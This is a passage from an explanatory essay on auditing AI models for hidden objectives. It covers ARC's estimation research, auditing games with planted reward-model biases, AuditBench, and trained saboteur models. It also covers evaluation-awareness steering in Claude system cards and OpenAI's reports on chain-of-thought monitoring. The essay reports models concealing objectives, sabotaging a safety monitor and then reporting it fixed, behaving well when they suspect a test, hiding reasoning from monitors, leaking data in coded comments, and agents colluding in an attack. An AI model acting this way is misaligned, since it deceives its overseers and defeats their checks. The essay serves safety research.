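For networks, ARC calculates how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron receives 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, where the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The result has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. If the neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, we can calculate without running the network that its average output is √5/√(2π), or about 0.89. In later layers the values are no longer independent or bell-shaped, so the algorithm also tracks more detailed statistics called cumulants. ARC reports that this method is more efficient than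 sampling for simple networks called multilayer perceptrons, on average over random weights. ARC has also launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms for such networks.

This progress is measurable, but it concerns untrained networks, whose weights are random. A hidden aim would come from training, which makes weights far from random, so the estimator would need advice about what training had put in them.

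### From watching training to preventing catastrophe

The 2026 post sets out how ARC hopes to get from these estimates to a safe model:

1. Monitor training and detect each new structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Convert that structure into advice for the estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to reduce this estimate until it is acceptably small.

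ARC wants to watch training because the finished weights may be impossible to decipher. Most cryptographers believe that software can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody could, in a reasonable time, learn more from reading its code than from running it. A network's weights might hide a plan in the same way. If the estimator received every fact as the model learned it, even a plan based on science unknown to people should raise the estimated probability of failure.

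None of these steps works yet on a model that might deceive anyone. The author describes ARC's ideas about turning structure into advice as half-baked, because ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He says it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find one. ARC has also spent little time recently on what the model should be aligned to, which he considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

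Matolcsi regards real inputs as a further major obstacle, because analyzing a network's structure can't reveal facts such as how often people ask for help with homework. ARC's answer is to learn such facts by sampling and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model, because training may have shaped the model to look good to people, or even to fool them. Nothing has shaped the world's data in that way, apart from possible deliberate poisoning. Matolcsi says that ARC has only recently broken this problem down into specific technical questions and hasn't yet worked on most of them.

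Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of ARC's plan. The author thinks it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but admits that nobody has stated the idea as a mathematically precise conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

### Christiano's return

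In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he will spend the next six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations of networks and using them to detect and address misalignment. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's approach as the most promising backup.

The approach assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also assumes that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if training can produce a behaviour, a similar search can find an explanation for it. He gives the second assumption less than even odds. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time, and he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI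 takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

A reader asked what an explanation would reveal about a chess program that sometimes chose not to play well. Christiano replied that the estimator would give the program a lower chance of winning those games, because the explanation would include whatever makes trying lead to victory. The word "trying" would never appear in the output. Similarly, developers could ask how likely an investigation of the model's actions is to uncover something terrible, and the estimate should jump when the model began an attempt to take over. This wouldn't help if the takeover left no evidence to find. Christiano says ARC would then have to ask about the causes of what people observe as well as the observations, which he describes as philosophical work still to be done.

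ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Christiano says that explaining its AlgZoo models, one of which has only 432 parameters, would be a huge milestone. One reader claims to have calculated the accuracy of several of them exactly from their weights, but has kept the software private. Christiano thinks that if the programme is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

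## Auditing models with hidden objectives planted in them

ARC is still far from being able to apply its calculations to any model that people use. Meanwhile, developers need to know whether their existing tools would detect a hidden objective. Auditing games like the one Olah's team played with image classifiers can test this. In 2025, Anthropic played one with a language model that had learned to pursue an objective and to deny having it.

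### A model that plays to its reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people can't score every reply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. They then use its scores to train the main model. If the reward model wrongly favours some habit, the main model can earn high scores by adopting it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) turned this weakness into an objective. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models favour, and to keep this secret. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with public weights. Both teams trained their models in three stages:

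1. The model learned from synthetic documents about 52 biases that a fictional Oxford study had supposedly found in reward models.
2. Further training favoured replies that exploited these biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage, to see whether the model would exploit them anyway.
3. Adversarial training taught the model not to reveal the objective under questioning.

Some of the biases are merely odd. Reward models supposedly like chocolate in every recipe and a film recommendation at the end of a reply. Others could do harm, such as a supposed dislike of replies that tell the user to see a doctor. For the Llama model, the score in the second stage was the number of biases that a reply had an opportunity to exploit and did exploit:

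reward = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃ + …

Here *a* is 1 if the bias applies to the reply and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is 1 if the reply exploits it. A hummus recipe that includes chocolate and gives quantities with needless decimal places scores 2, and an ordinary hummus recipe scores 0. The researchers sampled six replies to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring replies over the two lowest-scoring ones.

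Secrecy was itself a way to score well with the reward model because, according to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to replies that admit that flaws in this kind of training may affect a model's behaviour.

As training continued, Haiku also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of training. One of these was reward models' supposed liking for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. Training never rewarded such rhymes, yet Haiku added one about 85% of the time when asked for a one-line poem. In another test, a news article in the prompt described a new preference and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. Haiku's tendency to follow the reward model's preferences more than those of others grew by 11 percentage points during training. For Llama the increase was small and uncertain. Haiku therefore had something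 closer to a general aim than a collection of separate habits, although everything it had learned about that aim came from documents that researchers had written for it.

### Four blind teams

Four human teams investigated the Haiku model without knowing its objective, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing tools.

Direct questions were unlikely to work, because training had prepared the model for them. In user persona sampling, the auditor instead has the model write the user's next message. The model has learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but it may not do so when writing as someone else. In the original study, 1.2% of these samples revealed something about the biases. In third-person sampling, the model is given a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, for example by putting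 chocolate in recipes, and continues it from just before the explanation. Of these samples, 11.4% revealed something about the biases.

Such low success rates can be enough if the auditor draws many samples. At a rate of 11.4%, ten samples have about a 70% chance of including at least one revealing sample, and at 1.2%, a hundred samples have about the same chance. The auditor still has to recognise the revealing one among the others.

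Neither technique worked on the Llama model after its adversarial training, although both had worked before. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried each technique 100 times. A technique with a 1.2% success rate would fail in all 100 attempts about 30% of the time, so only the failure of third-person sampling clearly shows that Llama concealed its objective better than Haiku.

Auditors can also search the training data, which describes the fictional study at length, or look for relevant features with a sparse autoencoder. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, both interpretability tools and a program that searches the training data by meaning were key to winning. The two work well together because a feature can suggest what to search for. Sparse autoencoders seem to have contributed much less on their own, and in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments on the same objective,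 they didn't help an AI investigator that had no access to the training data. The autoencoder in the original audit also had an advantage, because the researchers had trained it on the altered model's own data, including the documents about the biases.

### Where the objective showed up in the activations

Anthropic's interpretability researchers later traced attribution graphs in the Haiku model. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, responded almost exclusively to the fictional study and its biases. When they gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation, the feature was active every time. Without that format, it was active for only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris.

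Training had apparently tied the objective to the assistant role. The objective was visible in the activations whenever the model was in conversation, although an objective can also be present in the weights without being active.

The researchers suppressed this feature and several related ones to find out whether the model was using them. Before suppression, the model ended its answers about top law schools by advising the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features cut these rates to 6% and 0%, and cut the probability of a rhyme about the poem from about 48% to 12%. When the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, however, most of the influence came from general cooking features, which bypassed the ones for reward model biases. Training had rewarded chocolate directly, so the model had learned to name it by reflex as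 well as to get high scores. An auditor who traced only this example might have concluded that there was no objective behind the habit.

These researchers knew the objective before they started. Their graphs show how it worked, but not that tracing would have uncovered it. The same limit applies to a feature that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found in their Llama model, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. The feature was active where the model exploited biases of many kinds, and also on the documents about the study. In the original Llama it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who relied on that meaning might have ignored it. The researchers don't know whether the feature would have helped a blind team.

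### Agents in place of human auditors

A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, and there are too few skilled auditors to run hundreds of trials. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore built three AI agents at Anthropic and tested them on models with planted behaviours (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025).

The first agent investigates a model by chatting with it, using interpretability tools and searching the training data. In one case, the tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. To check, the agent asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. In the Haiku game, the agent found the objective only 13% of the time, mostly because it fixated on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine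 their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has specified. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produces many transcripts that a person has to read.

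Bricken and colleagues developed the first agent on the same game they used to test it, so 42% may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. The agents also fail in ways that people usually don't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person, and vice versa. Anthropic has nevertheless used auditing agents in its assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main advantage for research is that they can repeat an audit many times, so researchers can give a tool to some copies of an agent, withhold it from others, and compare success rates.

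### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

*AuditBench* does this on a much larger scale. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as a preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or unfailing praise for people who say they work at Anthropic. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

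The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one additional tool. At the end it named up to ten possible hidden behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each set-up had 16 runs on every model. These are some of the averages:

| Additional tool | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
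| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The first three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. Both are black-box tools, and they helped the agent only when another model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat.

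White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools on every type of model. The most useful white-box tools were activation oracles and steering along a direction the researchers had derived from confessions. On the easiest quarter of the models, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

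There were exceptions, including one of the easier models, which argued against AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation as a subject to ask about. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with the best black-box tools.

#### From evidence to a finding

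Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also checked each tool's output on its own and found that tools which produced clear evidence often failed to improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

The agent may hardly use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, the agent never used it. When prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

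A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read the Petri transcripts asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and many of those questions were about ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour.

The third difficulty is thinking of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. The transcripts described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

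These failures support Lindsey and colleagues' view that forming a hypothesis is often the hardest part. They offer less support for the idea that current white-box tools solve the problem, though a more capable investigator might make better use of the same features.

### How the way of planting changes the search

*AuditBench* used two ways of planting a behaviour, and they produced very different targets. Transcript distillation trains the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 documents reporting that an AI called PRISM-4 shows the behaviour, and the model is then instructed to act as PRISM-4.

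Models trained on documents have learned a description of what they do, and they reveal it easily. The summary of *AuditBench* on Anthropic's research blog reports that before any training against confession, they confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. Text completion works particularly well on them, with success rates above 80%, probably because it resembles their training.

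The method of training against confession matters as much. The weaker method only gives the model examples of replies that don't confess. The stronger method, KTO, also penalises replies that confess, and it reduced confessions to about 2% for document models and 1% for conversation models. Averaged over all the tools, agents found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on document models trained with the weaker method, but in only 22.2% on conversation models trained with KTO. On this last group, the hardest, nine of the twelve additional tools gave the agent a lower success rate than chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

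Small choices in the training data can also make a tool look better than it is. Cywiński and colleagues first trained one of their secret-keeping models, which hides a word, on very few examples, all related to the secret. This biased the model's activations towards the word in general, which made the word unrealistically easy for white-box tools to find. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations and repeated the experiment.

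On the revised models, supplying the opening of a reply gave an auditor more than 90% success in finding the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools also helped, but less. Each auditor was a small language model that saw one conversation and the tool's output, and a sparse autoencoder may have hundreds of features active in a single conversation. To choose the most informative ones, the researchers scored each feature as

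score = average activation × log(1 / share of ordinary text in which the feature is active)

A feature with an average activation of 2 scores about 9.2 if it is active in 1% of ordinary text, and about 1.4 if it is active in half of it. The same features taken from the model before its secret training mostly gave no benefit, so the useful information came from the secret. But when somebody asks for the secret directly, the model can refuse without using it, and then the activations may contain little trace of the secret.

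The training algorithm affects what researchers plant in a model. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama only to imitate high-scoring replies, it exploited the biases in its training data more than before, but exploited biases held out of that data less. When they trained it on the contrast between high- and low-scoring replies, it exploited both kinds more. The first model had mostly learned habits, so an audit of it would have tested whether people can find those habits rather than a hidden objective.

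### What a successful audit is evidence for

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but so small a sample would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, even if the teams had worked under identical conditions. The agents' results come from thousands of runs, so their main weakness is what they measure. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the agent can name nine wrong ones without penalty, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

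Developers also want to know what it means if an audit finds nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a hidden objective before the audit, and *s* the chance that auditors find such an objective if it exists. If they never raise a false alarm, the chance that a model which has passed the audit still has one is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

Take an invented starting chance of 10%:

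| Chance of finding an objective | Taken from | Chance of an objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | The human teams | 2.7% |
| 58% | The best *AuditBench* tool | 4.5% |
| 22% | The hardest *AuditBench* models | 8.0% |

In the last row, the audit hardly changes anything. All three rows also depend on the assumption that a natural objective is as easy to find as a planted one, which critics of model organisms doubt most.

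One reason for doubt is that researchers gave these models their objectives in words. Searching the training data worked on Haiku because the data contained a description of the biases, and persona sampling works when a model can state what it has learned. A model that learned an aim from rewards alone might have no such description to repeat. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, citing Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so an aim that emerged gradually and affected many parts of the network might be harder to see. Such an aim might also be vaguer than a one-line quirk, so auditors could disagree about whether they had found it.

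The model may not represent what it does as deception. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing games for sandbagging*, studied models trained to underperform on purpose. Some detection techniques worked better on a model that had learned from prompted sandbagging. That model probably had a clearer representation of itself as sandbagging, and the team accepts that real sandbagging models might have no such representation. The team also suspects that its planted sandbaggers were too similar to harmless models that hadn't been brought to perform at their best.

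Defenders of model organisms reply that nobody can measure an auditor's success without knowing the right answer, and that planting an objective is currently the only dependable way to know it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues add that the objective in their model is plausible, because real models exploit flaws in reward models, which contributes to sycophancy. They also point out that methods from the original game later informed Anthropic's audits of models it released. A planted objective might be harder to find than a natural one in some respects, since researchers train these models specifically to resist auditors' questions.

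A tool's failures are still informative, because if it can't find a simple planted quirk, there is little reason to rely on it for something subtler. *AuditBench* also varies how its models are trained, so unlike a single model organism, it can reveal when a tool works only on models trained in one way.

#### Saboteurs trained on real work

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried to make both the models and the audit more realistic. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, using records of real work inside the company. They instructed a model to commit sabotage, recorded its replies, removed the instructions and the private reasoning, and trained on what was left. One of the three also learned from documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it act unethically. Two harmless models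 served as controls.

An automated agent then produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all of them correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each control. In one transcript, a saboteur that had to repair a crashing safety monitor made the functions that load the monitor's lists of warning signs return nothing, then reported the problem as fixed.

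The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of them, because all five models, including the controls, behaved erratically more often than the released Sonnet 4.5. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

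These saboteurs had not learned to hide from an audit, and each sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. Treutlein and colleagues expect small, deliberate shortcomings to be much harder to catch, since an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. A model that recognised the audit could also behave well until it was over. In one transcript, a saboteur reasoned this way when an employee pressed it to release another model without authorisation. It noted privately that its real goal was sabotage, that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it more autonomy for sabotage later. It looked up the authorisation code the employee had given, found that it didn't exist, and refused, which an auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded as good behaviour.

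## Checks for hidden motives in released frontier models

Developers who examine a model before release can't check their verdict afterwards, as an auditor investigating a planted objective can, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden aim. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as the suspicious saboteur illustrated. Anthropic has used white-box methods on its Claude models largely to find out how much this matters, while OpenAI has relied mainly on what its models write as they reason.

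### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, described what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release. Anthropic began with an open-ended search. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the model, then measured which features had become more active between an early stage of post-training and the final version.

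In tests that tempted the model to misbehave, several of the features that strengthened most were ones that respond to false statements, fiction or machine-generated text. Another responds to discussions of AI safety. In one set of tests, Anthropic measured these features on the prompts alone, so they can't have been reacting to anything the model wrote. Anthropic concluded that the model had come to represent the scenarios more strongly as artificial.

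Two features became less active, which suggested a real improvement. One responded to mystical, often harmful AI characters, and the other to prompts that described misaligned AIs. No feature for deception or secrecy stood out among the changes, but Anthropic called these experiments "far from airtight". An autoencoder can split a concept into pieces or miss it, so not finding such a feature is weak evidence against deception.

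A second method exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one. Anthropic changed the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next word:

amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

If the new model gives a word a score of 3 and the old model gives it 2, setting *α* to 1 raises the score to 4. With its scores adjusted this way, the model described scenarios as tests more often and sooner. In one example, it did so where the ordinary version had said nothing about a test, which suggests that the ordinary version had recognized the test to some degree without saying so.

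### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness can make misbehaviour look rarer than it is. Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 test runs as tests and behaves well in all 80, but misbehaves 5% of the time in the other 20. Testers would see one failure on average and estimate a rate of 1%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the rate in real use would be 5%.

Testers could discard the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test. But if it writes this in only 60 of the 80 runs it recognises as tests, 40 runs remain, with one expected failure. The estimated failure rate is then 2.5%, still half the true rate. As Anthropic points out, discarding runs works only if the model always voices its suspicion.

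Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the recognition itself. It chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent it. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including the four that had grown in training. Anthropic found the other four by taking the difference between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", as it had for its sleeper agent probe. It then steered the model away from each direction at every word.

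Weak steering has no visible effect and strong steering makes the model incoherent, so the researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error and excluded garbled replies. The table shows the model's behaviour in three sets of tests:

| Test | Mentions a test, without steering | Misbehaves, without steering | Misbehaves, with the most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios with a temptation | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
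| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some made it misbehave. Steering along ten random features of the same size produced no misbehaviour, so the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests without any steering. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for part, but not all, of the new model's improvement.

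In one scenario, the model worked for a company and could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a gap in record-keeping. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic steered it away from the idea of testing, it completed its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered model may therefore have refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model deleted the files without the written deliberation that usually accompanies such misbehaviour, so steering may instead have impaired its reasoning.

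A direction could also combine recognition of tests with something else, such as a disposition to behave ethically. Anthropic thought this unlikely because its pairs of prompts mentioned nothing good or bad. It also checked whether the features predicted misbehaviour in 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of the model. Among replies that didn't mention a test, they did so only slightly better than chance.

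These experiments measure how a model's belief about its situation affects its behaviour, but they don't identify its motive. A deceptively aligned model would behave better when it recognised a test, but so would a model if the test merely reminded it of its ethical principles. Anthropic favours the second explanation, because the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. In one simulation, it kept a mine running at full production after learning that toxic runoff was poisoning nearby villagers. This is some evidence against a hidden aim, though a model with such an aim might have found nothing worth pursuing in these scenarios.

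### Later Claude models

Evaluation awareness soon affected which tests Anthropic relied on. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it recognised a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations. In a passage from the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it left out the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

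In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic extended the white-box work to deception by omission, after isolated cases in which the model left out concerning information. It monitored the relevant features and had the model write as someone other than the assistant. The card also describes how the model's internal representations conflate role-play with deception. A monitor that relied on these representations could raise a false alarm whenever the model wrote fiction.

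Steering Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) to suppress its awareness of being evaluated made it modestly more cooperative with harmful instructions and had limited effects elsewhere, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's discussion of the system card in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may use the same suspicion to recognise people who are trying to misuse it. The released model would then keep that protection in real use, and tests of the steered model would understate its safety. The tests could also overstate its safety, because steering reduced what the model wrote about tests more clearly than it reduced unspoken recognition.

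Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model makes these findings part of a wider argument. First, experience with earlier models and knowledge of this model's training give reasons to expect no dangerous aim. Second, the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Third, the model was probably unable to undermine that assessment. For this last claim, Anthropic has to consider whether the model could tell it was being tested and how realistic the tests were. White-box results can support the argument, but its conclusion doesn't rest on them alone.

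In April 2026, Anthropic looked more directly for signs of bad intent in Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods, explains that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to find the features that mattered for a particular output. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature's activation changed slightly. The features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Their labels come closer to describing a motive than the label of a fiction feature does. But they have the ambiguity that Chalmers described, because an "avoiding suspicion" feature might be active when the model is trying to avoid suspicion or when it is reading about someone who is.

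Later cards regularly included white-box analysis. For Claude Opus 4.7, also released in April, suppressing evaluation awareness reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the card that covers both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, interpretability showed that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. This makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it isn't evidence of a hidden aim, because the actions served the user's request.

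The same month, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model voiced evaluation awareness much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had been modest so far, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching closely. In July it reported a further improvement in alignment for Claude Opus 5 (Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 5*). Such improvements become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests, unless developers also measure how much that recognition affects the results.

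*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write, that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that most of the evaluators are models from the same family, so they may share the tested model's assumptions. It claims that some conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. White-box methods can help with the first two problems, but they don't entirely avoid the third. For example, in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic used a language model to label most of the features.

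### OpenAI and written reasoning

Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI uses other models to monitor it for misbehaviour. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this monitoring was less reliable for Astra than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there.

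OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence. In one group of tests, a monitor had to answer a question about what the model had done, for example whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. OpenAI scored it with a measure called g-mean², which is

score = share of positive cases detected × share of negative cases cleared

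A monitor that detects 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72. Monitors that saw Astra's chain of thought, alone or with everything else, generally scored lower than they had with Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. But in two tests the difference remained when both models' chains of thought were equally long. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason.

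Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, sometimes because Astra was worse at hiding what it was doing. In one test where both models were told to leak confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. OpenAI did not interpret this difference as a sign that Astra had a weaker intention to hide the figures.

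OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or word fragments) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In another example, OpenAI asked Astra a quiz question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

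Astra evidently worked out that answer without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning for a harder task inside unrelated text, so concealment may be limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. But tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the range of such tasks is growing, and that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have increased about tenfold.

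When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems secretly during a coding task, Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that could see everything caught nearly all the sabotage, but OpenAI's production monitor sometimes failed to give it the highest priority, the level that alerts the security team. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests mostly measure ability rather than inclination. However, OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, which Sol had not done.

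#### Recognising tests without white-box methods

OpenAI judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Discarding runs in this way can't correct for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't voice.

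Apollo Research tested Astra for strategic deception and found that it voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised tests and Apollo had little time.

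Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. In AISI's simulations of difficult cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, these results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI is cautious about this explanation because, in real incidents, models from other developers had taken such actions after wrongly calling parts of their environment simulated. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 2 of 500 runs.

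#### Beyond the chain of thought

OpenAI's overview concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. The system card mentions monitoring activations, getting models to confess misbehaviour, and combining several methods. OpenAI is also studying whether it can reverse Astra's increased control over its reasoning, and whether training can make models easier to monitor without teaching them to conceal things. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that the current approach will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year.

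Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation without writing anything down. OpenAI is fairly confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried more that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

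In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger gives the main argument for looking at internals. As models become more capable, they can get better at acting aligned in tests, but they don't clearly get better at doing so without thinking about it, so overseers who could read those thoughts would not necessarily fall behind. He also doubts that a chain of thought will generally reveal a model's aims, because nothing in training ensures it. He would prefer to train models to report their intentions honestly.

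The argument is weaker for misbehaviour that needs no deliberate thought. The global-workspace experiments suggest that routine behaviour may leave little trace in the representations that are easiest to put into words. Training a model against its monitor might also teach the model to evade it, as with lie detectors.

### Inferring a motive after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents should have been isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to find out why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff, including Ajeya Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood spent six days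 at OpenAI.

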